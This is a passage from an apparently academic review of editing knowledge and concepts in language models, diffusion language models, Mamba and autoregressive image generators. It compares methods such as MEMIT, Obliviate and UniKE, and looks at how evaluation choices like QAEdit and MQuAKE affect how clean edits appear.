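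Working over the whole output in several passes made an editing method designed for autoregressive models fail, rather than making text easier to edit. Adapting the method removed most of the failure, and some of the remaining gap may also come from the method. With the same adaptation, AlphaEdit, which restricts weight changes to protect existing knowledge, reached 91% on LLaDA's four-token answers. LLaMA-3 reached a similar 89% with MEMIT, though this compares two editing methods as well as two models.

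Methods for editing image generators have mostly avoided this problem. ESD trains on partly denoised images, so it covers the intermediate states that MEMIT missed. TIME changes matrices whose text inputs are the same at every denoising step. Some of the apparent advantage of diffusion image generators may therefore come from editing methods designed for their generation process.

### Factual access states

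Bidirectional attention also changes what the key contains. When GPT reads "The Space Needle is located in", the state at "Needle" can't depend on the words that follow, but in a masked model it can. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) examined how this affects recall in LLaDA and Dream. They call the state from which the model looks up a fact its factual access state.

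Causal tracing was adapted for masked models by hiding the subject behind masks instead of adding noise, because these models encounter masks in training. In LLaDA, restoring all the subject's tokens in the first nine layers recovered 94% of the lost probability. Noise-based traces recovered much less at a single token, so recall may be spread over the tokens of a name rather than over distant parts of the network. The switch from noise to masks could also explain part of the gap.

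Restoring only the first attention layer recovered 24%, restoring only the MLPs in the next eight layers recovered 78%, and restoring both recovered 94%. Guo and colleagues then limited what the subject's tokens could attend to in the first layer. Attending only to the words of the relation, such as "is located in", preserved 84% of that layer's effect, while attending only to other tokens of the subject preserved 21%. LLaDA evidently mixes the wording of the question into the subject's state before it retrieves the fact.

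The researchers argue that an edit fitted to one sentence therefore covers only one of many possible keys. Their method, Multi-View Edit, makes many versions of the sentence by masking parts of the relation and adding text before or after it. It averages the keys from these versions and finds one value that gives the new answer in all of them. For questions asked in reverse, it hides the subject, keeps the new answer visible and installs a second association.

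On CounterFact, the extra versions of the relation raised success on rewordings from 53.7% to 67.9% in LLaDA and from 72.1% to 99.2% in Dream. This caused little or no loss of specificity, which rose from 57.1% to 73.7% in LLaDA and fell from 74.5% to 73.0% in Dream.

The rank-one formula shows how strongly another key $k$ triggers the edit. With $\bar{k}$ as the averaged key and $C$ as the summary of the layer's frequent inputs, the fraction of the change that $k$ receives is

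$$\alpha(k) = \frac{\bar{k}^\top C^{-1} k}{\bar{k}^\top C^{-1}\bar{k}}$$

In LLaDA, this fraction was 0.08 for reverse questions after an ordinary forward edit and 0.56 after the researchers installed a reverse association. It was 0.03 for prompts about neighbouring subjects. Using many versions of the sentence in the edit instead of one left the fraction for rewordings at about 0.61 but more than doubled the effect on the answer. The gain on rewordings therefore seems to come mainly from a better value. These results fit poorly with the idea that reworded questions barely trigger an ordinary edit.

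Reverse questions show more clearly what bidirectional attention contributes. On the BAKE benchmark, the unedited LLaDA preferred the requested answer on 22.4% of reverse questions. A forward edit left this almost unchanged at 22.5%, while the full method raised it to 63.2%. In Dream, the full method raised it from 20.3% to 83.6%. Published results for autoregressive editors show gains of less than three points, but they come from other models and from methods that mostly edit in one direction. The reverse fact still needs its own edit, as in GPT, but a masked model lets the method derive both edits from one statement.

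Answering freely worded questions remained difficult. On facts that the unedited models got completely wrong, the edited models gave at least partly correct answers to reworded questions in 25.5% of cases for LLaDA and 39.3% for Dream. Adding partly filled answers to the search, as in the repair for long answers, nearly doubled LLaDA's average score on these questions, from 0.187 to 0.352. The problem of getting from the question to the fact is therefore largely separate from the problem of writing the answer.

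### Mamba

Mamba is a language model that writes from left to right but has neither attention nor separate MLP layers. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. Each Mamba block computes

$$o = W_o\,(s \otimes g)$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $s$ carries information from earlier tokens through a short convolution and a recurrent memory, and the gate $g$ controls how much of it passes. The block then adds $o$ to the token's running state, so Mamba keeps the single stream while replacing the components that write to it.

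For causal tracing, the researchers replaced the subject with another real one, such as Michael Jordan with Pelé, and then restored states from the original prompt. The middle layers again mattered at the last token of the subject's name, and later layers mattered at the end of the prompt. But Mamba's components had less distinct roles than a transformer's. In Pythia, the MLPs act mainly at the subject's name, whereas every Mamba component with a strong effect there also had one at the end of the prompt.

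This mixing didn't prevent editing. On 2,000 CounterFact facts, ROME scored well across many early and middle layers, whichever of three matrices it changed. Editing $W_o$ worked best overall, even though that matrix contributes to both stages of recall. Edits to the gate's matrix failed abruptly at some middle layers, and edits to the matrix leading into the recurrent memory generalised poorly in early layers. The choice of matrix therefore matters, but a rank-one edit can work even when components don't have clearly separate roles.

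Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that the left-to-right task produces this pattern. A model reading in that order can't recognise the whole subject until the end of its name, which makes that a natural place to retrieve facts. But LLaDA's best editing site is also the last token of the name, even though its developers trained it from scratch without a left-to-right order. Reading in order may make recall more concentrated, which would fit LLaDA's weaker traces, but it can't be the only reason the best site is at the end of the name.

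### Choosing components within the single stream

Even within one architecture, side effects can depend on which parts an editor changes. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that an ordinary steering vector disturbs unrelated features because it shifts the whole running state, regardless of which components produced the behaviour. Their method uses the steering vector to choose which attention heads and MLP neurons to edit.

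For each component with weights $W_i$ and average input $\mu_i$, they measure how closely its average output points along the steering vector $v_i$:

$$g_i = \cos(v_i,\, W_i\mu_i)$$

If $|g_i|$ is no larger than a threshold $\tau$, the component stays as it was. Otherwise it receives a rank-one update along $v_i$, with the same sign as $g_i$ and a size of

$$\frac{|g_i| - \tau}{\rho - \tau}$$

where $\rho$ is a second constant, larger than $\tau$, that limits the total amount of editing. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.1$, a component with $g_i = 0.3$ gets a strength of 0.5, one with $g_i = -0.2$ gets −0.25, and one with $g_i = 0.05$ stays as it was. The method thus strengthens components that already push towards the behaviour and weakens those that push against it.

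Sun and colleagues report that, at equal performance on other tasks, this method beat the strongest steering method by 17.2% on safety and 9.8% on truthfulness. They ran the comparison themselves, but it weakens the claim that a shared stream makes side effects unavoidable. Many separate components write to that stream, and an editor can leave most of them unchanged.

### Autoregressive image generators

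Some image generators are built almost exactly like language models. They divide a picture into patches, represent each patch by a token from a fixed vocabulary, and predict the tokens one at a time from the prompt and the earlier patches. A decoder then turns the tokens into pixels. Liquid, for example, is a language model with image tokens added to its vocabulary. Text and image tokens pass through the same transformer, which has no U-Net bottleneck or separate cross-attention route for the prompt. If the bottleneck and cross-attention make image edits clean, erasing a concept from Liquid should be difficult.

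*EAR* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first applied ESD's objective to randomly chosen patches in Janus-Pro, an autoregressive image generator. The pictures degraded badly, and erasing "nudity" had no effect on prompts that used the word "naked". The paper gives three architectural reasons. The model has no cross-attention layers to edit, so the changes have to go into its main transformer. It also builds the picture patch by patch, so a change to one token can disrupt those that follow. Finally, its language model represents concepts in more detail than CLIP does, so erasing one word doesn't cover its synonyms.

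The alternative, EAR, trains on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention the concept. It adds up the error over a window of neighbouring patches before changing the weights. It skips windows with a small error, since these probably don't show the concept. The best window was 100 patches for nudity, 48 for churches and 24 for Van Gogh's style.

After erasure, a classifier recognised churches in 11% of the relevant pictures and Van Gogh's style in 8%, down from 100% for both. Image quality fell moderately, with the Fréchet Inception Distance rising from 25.4 to 29.6 for churches and 32.3 for Van Gogh's style. Nudity was harder to erase. The share of prompts that produced it fell from 57.7% to 24.8%, and the distance roughly doubled to 50.4.

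*Obliviate* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the damage to how earlier work built the training target. ESD subtracts the difference between a prediction with the concept's name and a prediction with an empty prompt. In a diffusion model, both predictions start from the same noisy picture, so the difference reflects the prompt. In an autoregressive model, the two prompts soon produce different sequences of patches. If each prediction continues its own sequence, much of the difference comes from comparing two unrelated pictures.

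Obliviate generates one picture that shows the concept and uses its patches for both predictions. Let $\hat{x}_{<k}$ be the patches before position $k$, and let $z$ be the original model's logits, the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. The target for position $k$ is

$$z_{\mathrm{tgt}} = z(\hat{x}_{<k}, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big[z(\hat{x}_{<k}, c) - z(\hat{x}_{<k}, \varnothing)\big]$$

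where $c$ is the concept and $\eta$ the strength. Suppose that the next patch can be red or grey. With the prompt "Coca-Cola logo" the scores are 2 and 0, and with an empty prompt they are both 0.5. For $\eta = 1$, the targets are −1 for red and 1 for grey, so the probability of red falls from 0.88 to 0.12. At a patch of background where both prompts give the same scores, the target equals the original prediction and nothing needs to change.

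The method also trains on every position of the picture at once, which a transformer can process in a single pass. It matches the probabilities of all possible tokens rather than training towards one target token, since several tokens may be nearly interchangeable. For explicit content in Liquid, matching probabilities gave a Fréchet Inception Distance of 15.4, compared with 23.2 for single target tokens.

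The table shows the percentage of images in which a detector found the concept, before and after erasure. The explicit-content prompts come from Ring-A-Bell, a benchmark designed to get around erasure. The last column gives the Fréchet Inception Distance for the explicit-content edit. All figures are from Shakibania and colleagues.

| Model | Explicit content | Bloody content | Coca-Cola branding | Image quality (lower is better) |
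|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 91.58 → 3.15 | 87.65 → 39.06 | 94.60 → 5.22 | 14.24 → 15.41 |
| Emu3-Gen | 82.10 → 11.57 | 86.94 → 56.78 | 98.74 → 4.14 | 12.14 → 15.33 |
| Janus-Pro | 55.79 → 1.05 | 94.74 → 77.83 | 87.77 → 0.18 | 12.39 → 12.31 |

These results contradict the strong form of the architectural explanation. A generator with a single shared stream lost most of its tendency to produce explicit content or a brand's logo, with little change in overall image quality. The large differences between columns also occur within the same three models, so the architecture can't explain them. Bloody scenes may be harder to erase because they vary more in appearance than logos do.

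The wording used for the erased concept also mattered. For Coca-Cola in Emu3-Gen, training with the brand's name left the logo in 4.14% of images, while training with a detailed description of its lettering left it in 91.19%. For explicit content, however, the more detailed prompt worked better in all three models.

Erasing several objects from Janus-Pro was less successful. When one or two object classes were erased, the detector found none of them, but when five were erased, it still found them in 47.56% of images. A score for following complex prompts also fell from 79.4 to about 75.

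Both groups evaluated their own methods, and EAR did less well when others tested it. Shakibania and colleagues found that EAR's published model for explicit content had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 31.63, compared with 12.39 for the original Janus-Pro. When they trained EAR to remove Coca-Cola branding, the logo still appeared in 85.61% of images. Obliviate has not yet been tested with prompts optimised against its own edited models, the kind of attack that exposed weaknesses in earlier erasures in diffusion models.

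The quality scores also provide little information about the edit's effect on closely related concepts. In the Coca-Cola examples from Liquid, the edit replaced the can's whole red-and-white design, not just the logo, with a more generic one. A specificity test would need to check other red cans and other soft drinks. Janus-Pro's results are harder to interpret because Fan and colleagues found that it responds to some unusual prompts with the same blue sky and dark silhouette, both before and after erasure. A detector would count these pictures as free of nudity even though the edit did not cause them.

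### Diffusion transformers

Diffusion transformers could test more directly whether convolution and the bottleneck explain the difference, because they have neither but still produce images by gradual denoising. There is little evidence from editing their weights. Shakibania and colleagues cite an erasure method for rectified-flow models, the family that includes FLUX, and note that FLUX.2 already uses concept erasure. These mentions show that developers consider such edits practical, but they include no measurements of success or side effects.

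Concept sliders are also weight edits. *Measured Sliders* compared two FLUX sliders that differed only in their training, so their very different results come from the training target, not the architecture.

To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to make the same edits in a U-Net and a diffusion transformer that were trained on similar pictures and use the same text encoder. They would also have to compare the side effects of edits that work equally well, because a weak edit can look specific just by changing little.

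## Whether the output and the task explain the difference

Shakibania and colleagues erased a brand's logo from three autoregressive image generators far more completely than they erased bloody scenes, so how well an edit works depends partly on what it changes. Image edits may look cleaner than language-model edits because small errors are harder to notice in a picture. Another possible reason is that image edits usually change visible attributes, while language-model edits change facts with logical consequences. A third is that many of the GANs learned only one kind of scene, so an edit had less to disturb.

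### Tolerance for small errors

An edit that slightly darkens a patch of grass in an image will probably go unnoticed, but one that makes a language model write 1987 instead of the correct year, 1978, makes the sentence false. In *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) identify two relevant properties of text. Text is discrete, so a token can't be changed by a small amount. Tokens also depend on one another, because grammar and meaning link words that may be far apart.

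Discrete output alone can't explain the difference, because autoregressive image generators produce discrete tokens too. Each image token stands for a vector in a learned codebook. The difference depends on whether tokens with nearby vectors produce similar results.

In *LANTERN*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this with the image generator LlamaGen-XL. Each time the model sampled a token, they replaced it with one chosen at random from the tokens with the closest vectors. They then scored the pictures on captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

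| Replacement chosen from | Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 25.06 | 0.3214 |
| 50 nearest tokens | 26.88 | 0.3120 |
| 100 nearest tokens | 30.76 | 0.3091 |
| 1,000 nearest tokens | 88.03 | 0.2715 |

Small random errors throughout the picture did little harm, but larger ones ruined it. Both scores are averages over many pictures, so a distorted face or a misspelt sign could have little effect on them.

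Jang and colleagues also looked for close neighbours in Vicuna-7B, a language model. The model first represents each token as a vector, and the vectors nearest to that of "hi" belonged to unrelated word fragments and codes for single bytes. Words do have substitutes, since "large" can often replace "big", so this result shows only that distance between these vectors is a poor guide to meaning in that model. A fairer comparison would replace words with others of similar meaning and measure how much worse the text becomes.

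Some of the other evidence is less direct. Shakibania and colleagues argue that many language tokens strongly constrain what follows, whereas image tokens often have several "visually synonymous" continuations. They cite *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (Chan, Corona and colleagues, 2024), which compared the statistics of image tokens and natural languages. It found that almost the whole image vocabulary appeared within the first 100 pictures, and that image tokens were harder to compress and had a weaker grammar. But tokens can be hard to predict without being interchangeable, like the digits of a phone number, where changing one gives the wrong number.

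Later work on speeding up image generators supports a limited form of the claim. In *PathRelax*, Lei, Dai and colleagues (2026) report that alternative tokens for the same position often have similar meanings and probabilities. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) reports that very different token sequences can reconstruct a picture about equally well, and that changes of the same size to the vectors can affect the picture differently depending on their direction. *CASCADE* (2026) adds that only some tokens are interchangeable in a given context. Different choices tend to lead to similar results in uniform areas such as backgrounds, which suggests that an error in grass matters less than one in an eye.

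These differences could make the same error rate look very different in text and in pictures. Suppose an edit has a 1% chance of changing each token, independently of the others. Then 87% of 200-token answers would contain at least one changed token, and any such change could make a sentence false. Liquid uses 1,024 tokens per picture, so almost every picture would contain a changed token, but a viewer might see no difference if the replacements were close neighbours of the original tokens.

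Text can also hide errors because its tokens are discrete. Suppose a language model always writes its most probable token, and its top two choices have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. An edit that moves 0.05 from the first to the second leaves the text unchanged, while one that moves 0.15 changes the word. This threshold may be why Niu and colleagues found that switching off neurons in BERT often changed probabilities without changing the answer. In an image, edits of either size might change the pixels slightly.

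Redundancy in image generation can hide the small errors an edit causes, but it can also help an unwanted concept survive the edit. Shakibania and colleagues suggest that several combinations of tokens can produce a similar logo, so training against one combination may leave the others available.

Jin and colleagues' analysis of diffusion language models helps explain why repeated revision doesn't give text the same tolerance. Some of these models gradually add noise to word vectors. If the vocabulary is large, even a fairly low level of noise can make it impossible to tell which word a vector stood for. Masked models avoid this by hiding whole tokens, but hiding a few important words can remove most of a sentence's meaning. They also learn to predict each hidden token separately, so tokens that are plausible on their own may not fit together. This resembles LLaDA's failures after editing,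 when it wrote "dance" or "trit" instead of "trance".

None of this work compares equivalent weight edits in image generators and language models. Jang and colleagues show that images can tolerate small token errors. This might explain why image edits are seen as cleaner, but that is unproven, because the errors an edit causes may not be small or random.

### One edit tested in text and pictures

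Testing the same edit in both media avoids some of these problems. Gao and colleagues did this with UniKE, a benchmark for unified multimodal models, which can answer in text and generate images. Each edit changes how the model completes a statement, such as making it say that tomatoes are blue. The researchers then ask for a picture with a prompt that mentions neither the old nor the new answer, such as one for a sliced tomato on a cutting board.

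UniKE covers 2,971 edited subjects. Of these, 964 involve an attribute (colour, material, shape, size or pattern) and 2,007 involve a relation (affiliation, creator, location or occupation). Gao and colleagues generated the attribute edits with a language model and took the relation edits from existing text benchmarks, including CounterFact. They test each attribute edit at up to four stages of difficulty. For an edit that gives peacocks a floral pattern, the stages are:

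1. A peacock against a plain background.
2. A peacock in a realistic setting, such as a tropical garden.
3. A peacock in a complex scene with other things, where the model has to apply the pattern to the right one.
4. A product that should inherit the pattern, such as a scarf inspired by the peacock.

The researchers left out stages where a picture couldn't show the difference clearly. With one image test for each relation edit, there were 5,535 tests in total.

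A large vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, evaluates the pictures by visual question answering (VQA). It receives a picture, a question about it and a requirement, such as that the banana must be green, and determines whether the picture clearly meets the requirement. This test is more specific than a CLIP score, but its results still depend on what the model can recognise.

Gao and colleagues tested three models, Ovis-U1, BLIP3o-4B and OmniGen2, with three editing methods, MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit. They applied the edits one after another to the middle MLP layers of each model's language component. The table gives PMET's success rates as percentages. For the last two columns, the edited model first generated information about the subject, which the researchers added to the image prompt.

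| Model | Text answer | Picture from the neutral prompt | Written reasoning states the new fact | Picture after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 72.2 | 9.7 | 53.6 | 28.3 |
| BLIP3o-4B | 76.3 | 18.5 | 53.2 | 19.3 |
| OmniGen2 | 76.2 | 11.4 | 52.0 | 16.0 |

The 18.5% for BLIP3o-4B was the best overall result for pictures from neutral prompts. The highest text score, about 92%, was for AlphaEdit's relation edits in OmniGen2, where about 13% of the pictures showed the new fact. The 92% and the 18.5% come from different models, editing methods and sets of edits, so they are not directly comparable, but the gap between text and picture scores is large within every combination.

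Part of the difference may come from wording rather than from the medium. The text test repeats the statement that the edit targeted, while the image prompt always uses different words. For attribute edits, text success fell by roughly 70% between the first and second stages, even though the new statements still named the object and the attribute. A text test with less familiar wording would therefore have shown a much smaller gap for these edits.

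The written reasoning was more robust. It included the new attribute only about a tenth less often at the second stage than at the first, and about a quarter less often at the fourth. Many edits that seemed to fail on reworded statements were evidently still in the model but needed a better prompt to appear.

Reasoning before drawing improved the overall image score for every combination of model and editing method, by 0.8 to 18.6 percentage points. But once the model has written that tomatoes are blue, the image generator receives a prompt asking for a blue tomato. The gain therefore shows that the model could recall the edit in words and follow its own description, not that the edit changed what the image generator draws for "tomato". Even with this help, Ovis-U1 stated the new fact in 53.6% of cases but drew it in only 28.3%, so it also had trouble following the description.

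### How much of the edit reaches the image generator

In all three models, a language model reads the prompt and passes vectors to a diffusion transformer, which draws the picture. Gao and colleagues call this link the conditioning pathway. For 100 PMET edits, they ran the same neutral prompt through the original and edited language models and measured the relative change in the output vectors:

$$r_F = \frac{\lVert C_{\text{edit}} - C_{\text{original}} \rVert_F}{\lVert C_{\text{original}} \rVert_F}$$

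where $C$ contains the vectors for the whole prompt. The change was 0.078 in Ovis-U1, 0.262 in OmniGen2 and 0.527 in BLIP3o-4B.

Ovis-U1 also sends these vectors through a fixed matrix that reduces them from 4,096 numbers to 1,536. If an edit's change pointed in a random direction, the part that could pass through the matrix would hold on average 37.5% (1,536/4,096) of its squared length. Gao and colleagues measured 34.8%, so no more of the change could pass through than of a random vector. The change stayed almost the same size from block to block inside the diffusion transformer, which suggests that the signal weakens before it reaches the transformer.

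A bigger change didn't guarantee a correct picture. In BLIP3o-4B, which has no such matrix, the change was about half as large as the original vectors, yet fewer than a fifth of the pictures passed. Gao and colleagues infer that the change also has to suit the way the image generator uses its input. An edit can be large enough to alter the next word without changing the vectors in a direction that makes the generator draw something blue.

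They also averaged the vectors over each prompt and measured how much the average changed direction, using one minus the cosine similarity. Reasoning increased this distance from 0.018 to 0.154 in Ovis-U1, from 0.018 to 0.092 in OmniGen2 and from 0.031 to 0.064 in BLIP3o-4B. With PMET, image scores also improved most in Ovis-U1 and least in BLIP3o-4B. However, the extra words would have moved the vectors even without an edit, and three models are too few to establish a general relationship.

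The editing methods searched only for changes that would produce the right word. The gap therefore shows that an edit's success depends on which output it was made for, even when one model produces both, but not that images are harder to edit.

Gao and colleagues didn't run the reverse test, which would be to choose an edit for its effect on pictures and then check whether it also changes text answers. Editing only the diffusion transformer would be uninformative, because these models answer text questions without it. The researcher would have to edit language-model layers that contribute to both outputs, choosing the edit that makes tomatoes look blue in pictures, and then ask the model what colour tomatoes are. If the text answers rarely changed, edits would seem to carry over poorly in both directions. If they usually changed, the problem would be more specific to carrying edits over from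 text to pictures.

### Attributes and facts

If a language model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, its answers about the tower's country, the language of nearby street signs and the currency in the gift shop should change too. Adding glasses to a face in an image generator requires little beyond the glasses and perhaps their shadow. An edit to a fact can therefore fail on many questions that have no equivalent for an edit to a visual attribute, including multi-hop questions, which combine the new fact with others. This would give language-model edits a worse reputation even if both kinds of model were equally easy to edit.

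The distinction is less sharp than these examples suggest. An attribute can also have consequences, since sauce made from a blue tomato should be blue. UniKE's fourth stage tests such consequences, and text success fell further there. Facts can also be edited fairly cleanly in an image generator. For example, ReFACT lost much less specificity on RoAD, which includes many people and roles, than on TIMED, which covers everyday things.

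UniKE's attribute edits did worse than its relation edits in all nine combinations of model and editing method, the opposite of what we would expect if visible attributes were easier to edit. Pictures generated from neutral prompts showed the new relation 0.5 to 7.6 percentage points more often than the new attribute. The difference in text was much larger, at 16 to 48 points.

This result is inconclusive because the editing methods came from research on facts, and their advantage on relations in text could carry over to pictures. The attribute edits, such as making a tomato blue, also contradict almost every picture of the object in the training data, which makes them stranger than giving a known person a new job. Gao and colleagues' main results include no scores for unedited models, so some pictures may have passed without the edit, particularly for relations with common visual signs.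 These results also include no measure of specificity, so they can't show which kind of edit does less damage elsewhere.

The researchers suggest that attributes are harder than relations to edit in text but easier to draw once the model has recalled them. Their results partly support this. Dividing the image score after reasoning by the percentage of cases in which the reasoning stated the new fact gives a rough measure of how well a model turns words into pictures. This ratio was higher for attributes than for relations in seven of the nine combinations, and both exceptions were in OmniGen2.

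How clearly an image can show a change may matter more than whether the target is an attribute or a fact. After reasoning, occupation was the easiest relation for all three models, since a uniform or a tool can show someone's job. Creator was among the hardest because a picture of an object rarely shows who made it, although text edits to this relation often succeeded. Among attributes, size was easiest and shape was hardest. The size prompts include a second object for comparison, which helps both the generator and the judge, so these rankings partly reflect how easy each change is to recognise.

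### Narrow training data

Bau and colleagues' church generator did not produce kitchens, dogs or pages of text, so removing its tree units could not damage those outputs. A language model trained on a large part of the internet has far more behaviour that an edit could disturb.

A simplified calculation shows how breadth could matter. Suppose that a model represents $n$ features as random directions $f_i$ of length 1 in a space with $d$ dimensions. Moving the activation one unit along another random direction $v$ changes feature $i$ by $v \cdot f_i$. The expected square of that change is $1/d$, so the expected total is

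$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (v \cdot f_i)^2 = \frac{n}{d}$$

With 512 dimensions, the total is about 2 for 1,000 features and about 98 for 50,000. The typical change to any one feature is roughly 0.04 in both cases. The broader model has more places where damage can occur, though it is no more fragile at each one. A test of 100 features would cover 10% of the smaller set and 0.2% of the larger one. Real models don't arrange their features at random, so these figures illustrate the argument but don't measure the effect.

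Existing experiments support this explanation only indirectly. Directions in h-space were harder to find in Kwon and colleagues' ImageNet model, but Haas and colleagues' narrow church and bedroom models also gave less clear directions than face models.

Narrow training data may even make edits harder. Shen and colleagues' face generator linked glasses with old age, and Bau and colleagues could rarely remove chairs completely from conference rooms. A broader training set could contain more exceptions, such as young people with glasses or conference rooms without chairs.

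Nishi and colleagues trained a small transformer only on facts about one invented world, but edits to it still weren't always clean. This is another reason to doubt that the output and the task explain the difference.

Bau and colleagues' results can't separate the effect of narrow data from that of the GAN's design. Researchers could test this by training one copy of the GAN on churches alone and another on many kinds of scene, until both drew churches equally well. They could then remove the same share of trees from both models' church images and compare the changes to the buildings. The broader model's other scenes would need a separate test, because an edit could leave churches intact but damage kitchens, for example.

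## Whether evaluation explains the difference

Comparing a church GAN with a broader one would require a score for how much edits damage each model's pictures, and the choice of score could determine the result. If the usual image tests miss more damage than the usual text tests, or the text tests count more things as failures, image edits will look cleaner even if text edits work equally well.

### What the usual tests miss

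| Output | Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Fréchet Inception Distance | How closely the statistics of many pictures match those of a reference set | Which concept has gone missing, and whether each picture fits its prompt |
| Images | CLIP score | How well a picture matches a text | Distortion in a picture that still suggests the right concept |
| Images | LPIPS | How different two pictures look | Whether the edit required the difference |
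| Images | Classifier detection | How often a concept appears | Poor drawing, and anything the classifier has no label for |
| Images | Selected samples | What the edit can achieve | How often it fails |
| Text | Exact answer to the edited prompt | Whether the model gives the new fact | Other wordings, and whatever the model writes next |
| Text | Paraphrases | Whether the new fact survives rewording | Facts that follow from the new one |
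| Text | Neighbouring facts | Whether similar subjects keep their answers | Other facts about the edited subject |
| Text | Multi-hop questions | Whether the model combines the new fact with others | Why an answer is wrong, since unedited models also fail many of these questions |
| Text | General ability | Knowledge and reasoning across many subjects | Damage to a few uncommon facts |

Most text tests have a right answer, so one wrong word can count as a failure. Most image scores are averages or degrees of similarity, so a picture can lose something important with little change in the score. There are exceptions. Orgad and colleagues, for example, tested TIME by the criteria used for editing facts and found a large loss of specificity. The choice of baseline also matters, since sparse autoencoders looked much weaker once *AxBench* compared them with simple alternatives.

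### Averages and whole answers

A calculation can illustrate how much the scoring rule matters, although it doesn't describe any real model. Suppose that an edited language model writes a 50-token answer and that each token is right with an independent probability of 0.99. The probability that the whole answer is right is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

so only about 60% of answers would pass a test that requires every token to be right. Now suppose that an edited picture has 50 patches, each with the same 1% chance of an error. The average score over the patches is 99%. The two models make errors at the same rate, and swapping the scoring rules would give the text 99% and the pictures 60%.

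Researchers don't always score text by the stricter rule, however. Many published results for language-model edits use the average.

### Stricter scoring of edited facts

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared the usual way of scoring edits with the standard way of scoring question answering. Their dataset, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three existing collections. For each model, they kept the questions it had answered wrongly, made one edit to correct each answer and asked the question again. Under question-answering scoring, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average in Llama-2-7b-chat. The usual scoring for edits gives about 96%.

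Scores varied widely between methods. GRACE and WISE, which put new knowledge in added components and leave the original weights unchanged, scored 1.2% and 21.6%. The other four methods averaged 52%, and a corrected version of ROME scored 58.5%. Harder questions explain little of the drop, because scores on the older datasets also fell. Across three models, average efficacy fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

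To find the cause, Yang and colleagues changed the scoring one step at a time, testing Llama-3-8B on 3,000 questions. The usual method gives the model the correct earlier tokens as it predicts each new one (teacher forcing). It also cuts the answer to the length of the correct one and counts the share of matching tokens. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the figures are percentages.

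| Scoring | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 100.0 | 96.7 | 92.9 | 99.6 | 76.5 |
| Another language model judges the whole answer | 100.0 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 99.2 | 70.0 |
| The edited model decides where to stop | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 30.1 | 4.6 |
| The prompt includes task instructions | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

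Judging the whole answer lowered ROME's score by only 1.3 points, so the gap between averages and whole answers explains little of the drop here. The answers are short, so errors have few tokens over which to build up. The large drop came when the model could write past the length of the correct answer. It often repeated itself or added something false or irrelevant. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name and then kept repeating it.

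Some of the failures therefore occur because the model continues with bad text after giving the right answer, not because a fact is missing. This is a defect for anyone using the model, but image tests have no equivalent. A picture has a fixed size, so an edited generator can't keep producing output after drawing the right thing.

QAEdit cast less doubt on the specificity of single edits, which had only minor effects on unrelated questions. Long series of edits did much more damage. After 1,000 edits in a row, efficacy averaged about 9% across methods and models, and specificity averaged 21%. Fine-tuning had the highest efficacy, at 40.5%, while ROME and MEMIT scored almost zero. MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in one batch, but no method reached 30% at any batch size.

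### Consequences of an edited fact

A model can repeat a new fact correctly without using it to answer other questions. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests this with questions that require a chain of two to four facts. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The question is where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. The answer used to be Emeryville, where Pixar is based, and should now be Beijing.

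The researchers used 3,000 such cases, which they corrected in 2024 because some of the facts conflicted. After ROME edited GPT-J, the model recalled 88.3% of the edited facts but answered only 7.4% of the multi-hop questions correctly. After MEMIT edits, the figures were 96.2% and 7.0%. The scoring was lenient, since the model got three versions of each question and needed to answer only one correctly.

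Before editing, GPT-J answered only 40.5% of the original questions correctly, even though Zhong and colleagues kept only chains in which it could recall every original fact. Most of the gap between 7.4% and a perfect score is therefore not due to editing, but the drop from 40.5% to 7.4% is still severe.

One likely reason is that ROME ties the new fact to the vector at the end of the subject's name. The question about *WALL-E* doesn't include the University of Glasgow, so the model has to work out that subject internally, and by then it may have passed the edited layer. Asking the model to write out its reasoning raised ROME's score to 19.9%, possibly because this puts the name into the text.

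*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates 240 questions in which the edited fact comes first from 359 in which it comes second. It scores the edited step, the unedited step and the full question separately, and tries redundant edits at different layers. A model can also reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning, so *PokeMQA* (2023) adds a score that counts an answer only when every intermediate answer is right.

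Zhong and colleagues also tested a method, MeLLo, that leaves the weights unchanged. It stores the edits as sentences, splits each question into steps and has the model check each intermediate answer against the stored facts. With MeLLo, GPT-J answered 38.9% of the questions, almost as many as before any edit. The model could evidently combine the new facts when given them as text, so the failures after ROME and MEMIT come largely from how those methods change the weights.

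The damage also depends on the edit and the editing method. A second set of questions uses real changes, such as a new head of government. When GPT-J wrote out its reasoning on this set, it correctly answered 46.8% of questions before editing, 38.2% after edits with MEND and 11.3% after edits with ROME.

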